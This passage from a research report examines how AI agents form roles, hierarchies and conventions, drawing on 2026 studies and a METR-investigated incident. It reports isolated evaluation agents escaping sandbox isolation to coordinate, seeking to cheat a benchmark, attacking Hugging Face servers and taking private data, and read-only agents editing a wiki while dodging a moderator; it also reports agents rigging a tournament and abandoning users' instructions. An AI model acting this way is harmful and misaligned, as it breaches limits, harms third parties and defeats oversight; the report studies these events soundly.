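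Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting differences between the agents. Another rearranges the rounds, which disrupts how the agents respond to one another over time. Ψ was typically higher than in the shuffled data in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce, so the test cannot identify which groups were coordinated. The pair test did better, with about 32% of groups passing.

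Shuffling also removes patterns that independent agents would produce by reacting to the same feedback. Riedl therefore added a baseline of simple agents that search for the number without adapting to each other. In a version of the pair test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups told to think about others had more synergy than this baseline. When Riedl instead removed steady trends over time from the three-level data, those groups failed the test and the other two conditions passed. Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data, which may be right, but changing the comparison still reversed which conditions passed.

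The conditions differed more clearly on another measure, which tested whether the current guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error. They did so only in groups told to think about others. However, the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl suggests that the agents were each aligning with the shared feedback and had not formed larger teams.

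Many groups also contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than the rest of the group, but these differences alone are weak evidence of organisation. When Riedl repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least 80% of groups in every condition had significant differences between agents, yet the groups solved no more than 14% of the games in any condition.

Riedl measured coordination in the GPT-4.1 groups, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. The designer had also asked for complementary roles by instructing the agents to complement others, although nobody had specified which agents should guess high or low.

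### Four checks for a claim of new structure

Suppose an observer claims that the depot's north courier has become an inspector, and that the others refuse handovers it hasn't approved. To test whether this happened by chance, the observer can shuffle the couriers' names across the jobs in the log, keeping each courier's total number of jobs the same. If the north courier made 34 of the week's 40 checks, and no courier makes more than 20 in any of a thousand shuffled logs, chance is a poor explanation.

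The north courier may still be checking parcels regardless of what the other couriers do, perhaps because it parks beside the shelf. The observer can test this by pairing the north courier's log from Monday with the other couriers' logs from Tuesday. If its checks match their handovers as well as they did in logs from the same day, there is no sign that the couriers were responding to each other. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to state what such a comparison preserves and destroys, and to try their method on cases with a known answer.

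The structure should also persist. Couriers that swap tasks every morning, so that each does all four over four days, would score 1 for division of labour each day and 0 over the whole period. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of social insects, calculates the score both for separate days and for all days together. A large difference between the daily and overall scores could mean that roles are dissolving, or that the group has a rota, which is itself a form of organisation. The order in which members change tasks would show whether they are following a rota or losing their roles.

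Ramesh and Taborsky's study of cichlid fish shows why a single observation is not enough to tell that a new organisation has formed. They gave 11 groups of similar composition two tasks, digging sand out of a shelter and driving off a predator, on three occasions at least a week apart. The groups' average scores for division of labour ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but only three groups kept consistent shares of work among breeders and helpers of different sizes across the repeats. Learning can also create temporary differences, because agents that learn at different speeds can look like specialists until the slower ones catch up. In about a third of Riedl's groups, agents changed their guesses at different rates, though Riedl also found differences that these rates could not explain.

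A third check is to replace members, as Rachum and colleagues did when they put untrained agents into an established hierarchy. If the depot's operator replaces the north courier with an untrained one, the newcomer may take up inspecting, another courier may do so, or the checks may stop. In the first two cases, the role has outlasted the agent that created it. This test works only if the newcomer does not inherit the old courier's parameters or notes, since it would then be largely the same agent. The operator can also replace all the couriers at once. If an inspector appears again, the reward or the environment probably produces the role, and the couriers need not have passed it on. A group that fails this check may still have been an organisation, because some organisations depend on one member.

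The most informative check is to disturb the structure and see whether behaviour changes. Riedl and Rosas point out that synergy in recorded data does not establish cause, and recommend experiments that change one factor at random. Removing the north courier would be a crude experiment, because losing any van affects deliveries. The operator could instead put the inspector's mark on randomly chosen unchecked parcels, and leave it off some the north courier has approved. If the other couriers accept the marked parcels and refuse the unmarked ones, they are following a rule about the mark. If they take both kinds equally often, the north courier may still be checking parcels, but its approval has no authority.

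## Language-model agents that choose their own roles and hierarchies

Most of the agents described so far could change their organisation only by editing a notation or adjusting numbers. An agent built on a language model can also describe a new organisation in words. In the depot, the north courier could write to its colleagues, "I'll check damaged parcels from now on, so please don't hand over anything I haven't marked." The courier would be proposing a role, a rule and a right of refusal. The other couriers can read the message and object to it or follow it, even if the designer's notation has no way to represent the role, the rule or the right.

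These agents also usually learn through their notes and their context (the text a model reads before it responds) rather than through changes to their parameters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis from learning during training to learning while the model is in use.

In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), either a human expert or a language model paired with a critic, rather than the workers themselves, designs a hierarchy for each task. The hierarchy is a tree with one leaf per worker. The inputs are the task, the available workers and their capabilities, with no record of how earlier hierarchies performed, so this step involves no learning from experience.

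### Four ways of handing out roles

In March 2026 Victoria Dochkina published a much larger experiment, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, in which the workers could choose their own roles. It covered more than 20,000 task runs, 8 language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business and technical problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. Dochkina tried eight protocols, meaning fixed rules for who acts when and who sees what, and reported four in detail:

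- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work at the same time.
- Sequential: the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of all the agents before it, then chooses a role and contributes, or sits the task out.
- Broadcast: all the agents announce at once which roles they intend to take. After reading the announcements, they all make their final choices at once.
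- Shared: all the agents choose at once and independently. They can read which roles agents took in earlier tasks, but not what the others are doing now.

A separate language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on four criteria, which gave a quality score between 0.25 and 1:

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + readiness for use) / 16

| Protocol | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
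|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | 0.503 | – |

The columns are not comparable because the groups of eight also worked on harder tasks. In the groups of 16, the fixed order scored about 1.7 points higher than the coordinator, out of a possible 16. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the fixed order had a similar advantage of about 12%.

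Shared, the fully autonomous protocol, did worst. Dochkina attributes this to agents choosing at the same moment and duplicating each other's roles, as if two couriers both decided to inspect parcels while nobody loaded the vans. Agents under Shared could also consult a record of earlier tasks, but this did not make up for being unable to see which roles the others were choosing. Under Sequential, agents adapted to their predecessors' work within a task and chose their roles again for the next one.

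Dochkina concludes that designers should supply a mission, a protocol and a capable model, and let the agents choose their roles within limits that humans set. However, the comparison between Sequential and Coordinator does not isolate the effect of choosing roles, because Sequential agents also read finished work. The coordinator's workers cannot do this because they all work at the same time. A test with a fixed order and assigned roles would separate the two effects.

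The closest available test compared free roles with fixed roles in groups of eight. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, free roles scored 0.594 and fixed roles 0.574, a gain of only 3.5%. Much of the 14% advantage over the coordinator may therefore come from reading finished work.

The same test with GLM-5 gave the opposite result. Free roles scored 0.519 and fixed roles again scored 0.574. Dochkina infers that agents below some threshold of capability do better with a rigid structure. This is plausible, but the evidence is one model on each side of the threshold, and GLM-5 is also among the strong models that did better under Sequential than under Coordinator. Both results could be correct, since the set-ups differed. In that case, whether GLM-5 can manage without assigned roles depends on the protocol, and no single threshold separates strong models from weak ones. Dochkina also reports that weaker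 models sit out too many tasks, but GLM-5 sat out only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

The largest groups provide little evidence about organisation. Quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, but these groups had the simplest tasks, and about 45% of the agents in the groups of 256 contributed nothing.

### What role names and hierarchy depth can show

Groups of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, but the names could vary much more than the work. In the depot, "damaged-parcel inspector", "parcel quality lead" and "handover checker" would count as three roles even if all three did the same job. Groups of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, only four more, so the total probably depends more on the tasks or the way of counting than on the structure of the group. Finding out how many roles there were would require comparing what the agents contributed.

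The agents also kept no lasting positions. A measure of role stability fell to nearly zero as they invented new roles for each task. The order of turns did persist, but Dochkina had specified it. The protocol also told agents to choose a role, so the design explicitly left that choice to them. In separate experiments, agents built up profiles of their skills and received work that suited them, and their roles became more stable as the groups grew. Experience did carry over in those experiments, but their design came much closer to specifying lasting specialities.

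The evidence for hierarchy is also thin. Dochkina measured depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another in a run. The average was 1.22 for the simplest tasks, 1.06 for the next level, 1.30 for the third and 1.56 for the hardest, so depth did not rise steadily with difficulty. There is still a real difference between the simplest and hardest tasks. If no chain was longer than two agents, 56% of runs on the hardest tasks had a second level, compared with 22% on the simplest.

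A chain of dependence is also different from a chain of command, since a courier can wait for another's traffic report without taking orders from it. Tasks at the third level have phases that depend on each other by design, so at least some of the chains may have come from the tasks. Quality fell to 0.614 on the hardest tasks, and the experiment cannot show whether a flatter group would have done better or worse.

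Language models produced all these scores by grading written answers to synthetic tasks, and nobody carried out the plans. An agent that has read all the earlier contributions can easily make its own consistent with them, which earns marks for coherence whether or not the plan would work. Dochkina acknowledges that the grading models may be biased, for instance towards longer answers, and says that comparing them with human graders is a priority.

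### Managers, and leaders nobody appointed

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* by using tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code or finding the source of contaminated groundwater. Teams of ten copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B worked on each task for 12 hours. They had a shared forum but no roles or manager. In a second version, one agent assigned the work and the other nine could communicate only with it.

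On the three tasks reported for this comparison, the managed teams did worse than both the flat teams and the same number of agents working alone. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 out of 100, while the average flat team scored 76.5. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) likewise found that flat teams did better on reasoning tasks. These results, which rest on a more objective score, support Dochkina's finding about central coordinators but have the same weakness. The managed teams lost their forum when they gained a manager, so the harm may have come from the communication bottleneck rather than the manager's authority.

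Agents in the flat teams began to reserve experiments without being told to. On the groundwater task, an answer consists of nine numbers, and each agent can submit an answer only once every two minutes. In 86% of the teams, agents began to announce which numbers they would try next so that nobody else would waste an attempt on them. Once one agent did this, 88% of its teammates followed. The forum's instructions had told agents to check the board before each experiment but had not mentioned reserving one. The practice was far less common on other tasks, and it worked imperfectly. In two runs that Wang and colleagues checked closely, a third of the reservations were for numbers that a teammate had already tried.

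The researchers found a lasting leader, one agent that gave most of the instructions throughout, in only five of the 707 runs they examined. In one of these runs, which had a team of five, agent 2 took over the planning eight minutes after a teammate found a promising region of the problem. For about five hours, it divided the search, declared some directions closed and assigned numbered steps to named teammates. It also told agent 4 to wait. The submission log shows that agent 4 then cut its rate of attempts by more than half and that the others carried out their assigned steps.

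The log shows that the other agents changed their behaviour when agent 2 gave an order, which is much stronger evidence than a list of role names. The design had no ranks, so agent 2's position was a new kind of structure. It was not obviously a better one, since the team finished fourth out of ten. The agents learned from posts and their own results during the run, while their parameters stayed the same. Their designers had given them the forum, whereas the OpenAI agents of July 2026 were meant to be isolated.

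Telling agents how to organise themselves can have little effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One set of instructions only told them to form teams. Another prescribed the types of team, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive. The games were bad in all three cases, and the instructions made little difference.

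The choice of model mattered more. Swarms built on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Swarms built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 swarms both shared work and completed a high proportion of their changes. These differences did not come from learning during the task, although agents could learn from the forum and the shared code as they worked. Every game was poor, so a chief executive might still help agents that were better at making games.

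### Why copies tend to choose alike

Copies of one model that read the same instructions find it hard to divide work because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate lines of work on the code. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, with each agent making its own project, more than half of the agents chose one of two types of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

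This helps to explain the ranking of Dochkina's protocols. Under Shared, copies of a model see almost the same information at the same time, so they are likely to pick similar roles. Under Sequential, agents act in a fixed order, and each reads a longer record than the previous agent did. These different contexts give the copies a reason to act differently, even though the order doesn't assign them roles.

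A designer can also supply the differences between agents by mixing models. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had agents plan a project, such as a food-delivery app, in group chats with no assigned roles. Two language models labelled each message for behaviour such as taking the lead or agreeing. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each behaviour, the agents' profiles had an average similarity of 0.85 when all were copies of one model and 0.56 when the group mixed models. Showing agents the models' real names raised the similarity in mixed groups to 0.77.

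In a control experiment, agents that worked alone showed almost none of these behaviours. El Kandoussi takes this to confirm that the differences came from interaction, but a lone agent has nobody to agree with or lead, so the result is partly true by definition. The study did not measure how good the plans were. The agents could learn only from the conversation they were in. One member of the mixed groups always crashed, and others occasionally took over its work or redistributed it, which this report would call reassignment.

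Assigned roles are another way to make copies of a model behave differently. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from teams that solved mathematics problems. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 84.6%. Part of this rise may come from the new instructions, which asked every agent for its best current answer. The roles made the agents specialise but did not improve the team's first answer.

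Copies can still specialise without assigned roles if they have time and a way to see each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. As they searched, the 45 agents built their own tools and learned, through those tools and their context, to concentrate on particular types of flaw.

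The swarm built on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a set part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and within those areas the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to choose where to search. Anthropic gives no measure of how specialised the agents became or how long each kept its speciality, so they are hard to compare with the repacking courier or the apple-eating agents.

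### A village with a score for settled work

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, tried to measure a lasting division of labour. They simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with two families of six and six agents who had no relatives. They wanted to know whether the village would develop a pattern that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, in which obligations are strongest towards close kin and weaken with social distance.

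Each round had five steps:

1. The software grouped the agents into communities, using scores from 1 to 5 that the agents gave each other for closeness.
2. The agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their time between three types of goods.
3. Each agent decided how to divide its own time.
4. The software pooled each community's goods and shared them out according to the agents' preferences.
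5. Each agent rated what the others had done, judged them morally, and updated its closeness scores, beliefs and plans.

The language model's parameters stayed fixed. The agents learned through the records they updated in the last step, and the software also raised an agent's skill at a type of work based on how much time the agent had spent on it.

The measure of settled work is a "lock-in score". Ji and colleagues define it in two different ways. One compares an agent's skills with the goods it prefers to consume, and the other compares them with how it divides its labour. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions:

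lock-in = (labour · skill) / (|labour| × |skill|)

The score was 0.972 in villages where all agents began with equal skills and 0.985 where groups began with different ones. However, it measures steadiness more than specialisation. An agent that has all three skills at 2 and splits its time equally among the three types of work scores exactly 1. A whole village of such agents would also score 1, although they would all do the same mix of jobs.

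An agent that spends all its time on one job starts with a score of 0.58. Practice raises its skill at that job from 2 to 32 over 30 rounds, which brings the score to 0.996. Almost any agent with a fixed routine will end up with a high score, because its skills come to match what it does. Neither this score nor the version based on preferences compares agents with each other. The mutual-information measure from the previous section would have distinguished a village of specialists from one of generalists.

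A comparison with simpler agents supports the same conclusion. Without the ratings, moral judgements and closeness scores, the village reached 0.979, slightly above the full version's 0.971. Ji and colleagues conclude that stable specialisation comes largely from the language model, though it may also come from the arithmetic.

Their results on families are more interesting. Proposals within a family made up 34.2% of the total, and proposals between the two families only 6.9%. But the researchers had created the families and started relatives off with high closeness scores, so the design favoured this pattern.

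They also found that agents that made more proposals had more authority, measured by how closely others' work matched what the agent had proposed to them. Part of this link follows from the definition, because an agent that proposed nothing to others had zero authority. Authority stayed unequal throughout the 30 rounds, but the published distributions do not show whether the same agents always had the most. It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models, because the paper prints identical figures for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on four measures, which looks like a copying error.

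### How conflicts ended

The villagers shared what they produced, so they had some reason to cooperate. Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions conflicted. It told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model it tested, the copies quickly took each other for opponents and interfered with each other's work.

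Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts with each model and grouped them by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed a truce, or the conflict was still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of these truces, one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done. The agents' parameters were again fixed, and they learned about each other from messages and from what they found on the shared machine.

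In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a tournament to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers left the program to the winner. The agent working in Rust privately expected its language to win and looked for measures that would favour Rust while appearing neutral. The set-up had provided three equal workers and no way of resolving a conflict, so the agents had created both the tournament rule and the winner's right to control the program. The arrangement was orderly, but two of the agents had agreed to abandon their users' instructions. In other truces, the agents asked for a human to step in.

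### Discovery or imitation

Tournaments, leaders and reservations are familiar from human life, and language models are trained on large amounts of text about them. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of "a thin line between emergence and retrieval". Their example is Project Sid, in which up to 1,000 agents in the computer game Minecraft became farmers, miners and guards and followed rules on taxation. The agents' training text probably contains many descriptions of villages with these roles.

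Researchers have argued this point in most detail over a simpler case. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), pairs of agents drawn from a population each picked a word from a list, gaining points if their words matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its past rounds and could learn from them in context. After many rounds, whole populations settled on one word, although no agent saw the whole population.

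Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might simply be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They gave the instructions to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge.

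Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their study in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked the models who the opponent was, every answer described a single player, not a population. If each pair had locked in its first successful word, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different words and the population would not have agreed on one. Small groups of agents that always used another word could also overturn an established convention, whereas agents following a memorised script should have resisted the change.

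The reply makes a good case that recall alone does not explain which word wins. The words were interchangeable, so no text could have shown the agents which to choose, and the outcome depended on which agents met. But roles in a team are not interchangeable. Text about work describes teams led by managers far more often than, for example, teams in which authority passes to whoever found the last error. Training could therefore determine much more about how agents organise a team than about which word they choose.

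Agents can also talk about institutions without forming them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied some 27,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and counted almost 100,000 mentions of governance and nearly as many of the economy. It concluded that the agents had spontaneously developed human-like institutions, but a count of mentions doesn't show whether any agent obeyed a rule. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined influence on the site and found no lasting leaders. Agents largely ignored feedback and did not adapt to those they interacted with, so there is little sign of learning either.

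The depot's designer has to deal with an unplanned inspector whether or not the agents copied the form, so copying matters less to this report's question than it might seem. But it does affect how much credit to give to learning in the depot. If the idea came from human text, most of the relevant learning happened when a company trained the model, and the couriers' experience with damaged parcels only prompted them to use what the model had learned. Copied forms should also be easier for a designer to anticipate, because management books already describe them.

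Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting agents in settings where familiar organisations work badly. Anthropic notes that passing on information takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, and that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will, neither of which is true of employees. If agents kept appointing managers who slowed them down, they would probably be imitating firms. Starting with managers and dropping them after poor results would be better evidence of discovery. The teams that Wang and colleagues studied rarely had leaders, but this fits either explanation, because agents that share short notes and reserve tasks on a forum could be imitating programmers on the internet, who often work together without a boss.

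## The 2026 case of isolated agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents built on OpenAI models organised themselves, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. They did so without a forum like the one Wang and colleagues gave their agents.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by accident. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about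 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents broke into its servers and took private data.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' organisation comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own account the same day as METR's report.

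### From no links to a chain of delegation

The specified organisation had a single role, an agent working on its own task, with no links between agents, no authority and no division of work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of its training and evaluation settings let a model delegate work to other agents, but most are meant to keep agents apart. Because this was an evaluation rather than a training run, the agents' parameters stayed fixed. The agents learned from their own results and from what they read on the board, which also kept the findings of agents that had stopped running.

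The first conventions appeared within hours. Agents chose names for themselves, often based on their tasks. For example, 23619B and 23619E were apparently two agents with the same task. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, so without names it would have been hard to tell them apart. A typical message gave the names of the sender and recipient, a label such as "ask" or "answer", and the label to use in a reply. METR counted almost 25,000 messages to particular agents, using a rule that probably missed many others.

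Names that referred to tasks also helped agents find others with the same task. Some of these agents formed teams, in which anything that worked for one member should work for the rest.

About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it notes on the work so far and let it take over. The newcomer thought too many agents were duplicating each other's work and began handing out assignments. Most of these were for one large project to find a general way of getting a passing score on impossible tasks. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 10% across all its active periods. Its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active.

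Nobody had appointed this agent, and it probably had the same parameters as most of the agents it directed. It differed from them in having the founder's notes and enough budget to follow a project for days. Copies of a model tend to make similar choices, but these agents had arrived at different times with different budgets, which gave them a reason to take different roles.

Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had at some point received an assignment from the coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The figure counts these agents whether or not they carried out the assignment.

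The coordinator made some long-running agents recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information. In the depot, this would be like asking a courier at the end of its shift to drive into a flooded street so that its colleagues could learn how deep the water was. Recruiters sometimes put strong pressure on agents. One agent agreed to an experiment, saying "We should obey collective", then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment, and it apparently went ahead.

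When the attack on Hugging Face gathered pace on 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects to join it. New coordinators assigned them to particular parts of the work, which the agents called lanes. The move to the attack was the largest change in what the group did, and it probably owed more to a shared aim and a discovery that one agent had posted than to orders from coordinators. METR had AI tools classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 seemed to want information about how the test was scored, and only 25 seemed to be motivated by an assignment or a division of labour.

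### Holds, vetoes and owners

With so many agents working on the same files and machines, they needed ways to avoid spoiling each other's work. They developed a small set of rules, each of which worked in some cases and failed in others:

| Rule | Meaning | A case where it worked | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | Others should stop acting on something shared | An agent waited for permission after a coordinator of the attack called a hold | An agent ignored requests to pause and kept blocking another agent's work |
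| VETO | An objection that stops a proposal | An agent gave up a plan to email the owner of a dataset | An agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead |
| Owner | One agent is responsible for a shared file or project | A teammate gave notice before it replaced a missing file | Another agent overwrote shared code during a hold |

The most revealing case involved a missing file. In a team whose members METR identifies by letter, only agent B was supposed to change this file. It disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that agent C had once waited for a certain time before acting in an emergency, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown to give others time to object. Nobody did, so D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D.

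No agent seems to have written a rule for absent owners, so D inferred one from how C had behaved. D could have replaced the file at once but waited because of the rule, which is good evidence that ownership affected behaviour in this team.

A veto depends on other agents reading the proposal in time. In the case with the 40-second window, silence meant only that no other agent had read the message and replied before the window closed. Agents that worked through long tasks and checked the board now and then could hardly have replied that quickly, so the agent had formally followed the rule without giving anyone a real chance to object.

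### How the mailbox caught on

Agents did not adopt every useful idea straight away. They adopted the personal mailbox, a section of the board reserved for messages to one agent, only on the second attempt.

By the evening of 9 July, the main list of messages had become too long to read easily. At 21:13 UTC, an agent created a mailbox, announced it on the board and asked another agent to reply there, but no agent ever used it.

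About five hours later, 23619E ran into the same problem. METR believes that the agent had not seen the first mailbox and reinvented the idea. 23619E noted in its reasoning that a mailbox was not the existing convention and that it might introduce one. It created an inbox and posted instructions for using it. A few minutes later it tried to answer 23619B through an inbox of the same kind, found that 23619B didn't have one, and went back to the main list.

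About five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. It then created its own inbox, and the two agents wrote to each other there. By 11 July, 23619E's inbox held 12 messages.

About eight hours after 23619E's invention, a third inbox appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it and decided to use "this new convention", in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found, since the earlier agents might each have had the idea independently. The copying agent's own inbox collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, the number of messages that used mailboxes had reached 19,504, by METR's count.

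An agent gains nothing from creating a mailbox until other agents write to it. Both inventors had announced their mailboxes, so an announcement was not enough. The second may have succeeded because 23619E already had a regular partner with the same task, and two agents are enough to make a mailbox useful. It may also have been luck, as there are only two attempts to compare.

Each agent that opened an inbox was trying to make its own messages easier to find. Together they changed how the group communicated, though no agent had planned a system of inboxes for the whole board. This fits the narrow definition of self-organisation fairly well, although any agent willing to spend the time could read the whole board.

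### Why agents began to sign their messages

Holds, vetoes and permissions to proceed all depend on who sends them, but any agent could post on the board under any name. For more than four days, the agents trusted each other to use their own names. At around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent by accident, and set off an action that should not have happened. Another agent noted in its reasoning that somebody might do this on purpose.

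The remedy was the digital signature, a standard method in which the sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Other agents can check the code against the sender's published public key. An agent that was coordinating much of the work that day published its public key at 07:33. It also posted a policy that future permissions to proceed would need a signature, citing the impersonation. By 09:50, 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages.

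The scheme had gaps. Some agents checked signatures before acting, but at least one considered checking, decided not to, and then reported that it had acted on a signed authorisation. A signature also proves only that a message comes from whoever first published the key under that name, not that the sender has any right to give orders. The board had no procedure for granting such a right.

### What the group failed to do

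The agents did not find a general way to get a passing score during the period that METR studied. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Many of them already had an answer that would have passed, so the project, including the attack, did nothing for their scores. Their good coordination helped spread the mistaken belief, because agents that joined the board learned it from the others and planned around it.

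METR still judges that the group reached several technical milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments yielded information only after the agent that ran them had stopped, so only other agents could use the results. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much the rest of the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that saw the attack on the board, judged it unethical and "walked away". But most agents that expressed doubts carried on. METR's search found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

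At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. All eleven agents that its tools had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning, and activity dropped sharply. This was an accidental version of the check in which an observer replaces a group's members, and the organisation partly survived it. A new coordinator was at work the next day, and after 13 July a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing.

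This is a weak test because the later agents could read everything the earlier ones had written. A better test came a week earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the same system since May, until OpenAI wiped it on 6 July. Within three days, new agents had built another board and another agent was coordinating them. METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe, but in it, too, an agent seems to describe another as coordinating. So the model and its surroundings probably tend to produce this kind of organisation, even when the individual agents are replaced.

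### A crowd after a disaster

Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in a disaster. Simon works at Microsoft Security and has studied how people communicate during attacks and emergencies. When their usual channels fail, people gather on whatever channel remains, form new groups, invent conventions, and often make sacrifices to help strangers. Simon finds all of these patterns among the agents of July 2026, and some in a separate incident on a wiki.

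The wiki incident began in May 2026, when OpenAI agents were doing timed research tasks on the web. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. But they made about 17,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers that had been almost dormant for a decade, and used it to share answers and advice. The edits appeared under more than 3,700 names, but an agent could use several. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs the episode from the wiki's records, estimates that there were roughly a thousand agents and reports that they converged on common message formats within a day. When a volunteer moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, the agents gave backup pages names that came last in the alphabet.

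The two cases support some of Simon's claims better than others. In both, agents gathered on an improvised channel and developed shared conventions, but only the July incident provides evidence of a hierarchy or of agents that risked their own tasks for the group. Simon warns that the incidents are not independent, because the same company developed the models in both.

Simon cautiously calls the structure that formed in July an emergent hierarchy, meaning only that some agents temporarily delegated work and others accepted it. The record does not show stable ranks, enforceable commands, or control over resources. The first coordinator's share of assignments fell from 20% to 5% in two days, and an agent that ignored a hold faced complaints but apparently no penalty. In MOISE+ terms, the agents had communication links and a habit of cooperating, but not authority links. The difference from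 designed systems is limited, though, because the software that enforces MOISE+ specifications also leaves agents free to ignore an authority link.

The comparison with disasters is less convincing as an explanation. People in an earthquake lose channels they relied on, whereas these agents never had one in this test. Simon's method also starts from behaviour that investigators had already picked out as striking and then looks for a matching concept in research on people, and decades of disaster research will usually contain one.

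Simon suggests, more usefully, that agents organise when they share a pressing task. This might explain why the agents on Moltbook, who had no such task, talked about institutions without building much. The incidents cannot confirm this, because the Moltbook agents also differed in their models, training and instructions. Simon also cites a counterexample, a benchmark called Silo-Bench. Its agents could succeed only by coordinating, and they communicated actively but failed to combine what they knew.

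### How far the record can be trusted

METR's investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on AI agents. These readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made errors that took some time to catch and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was. One automated search looked specifically for team structures and coordination, but the investigators did not have time to read much of what it found. The published account of the organisation therefore relies more on selected episodes than on a survey of the whole board.

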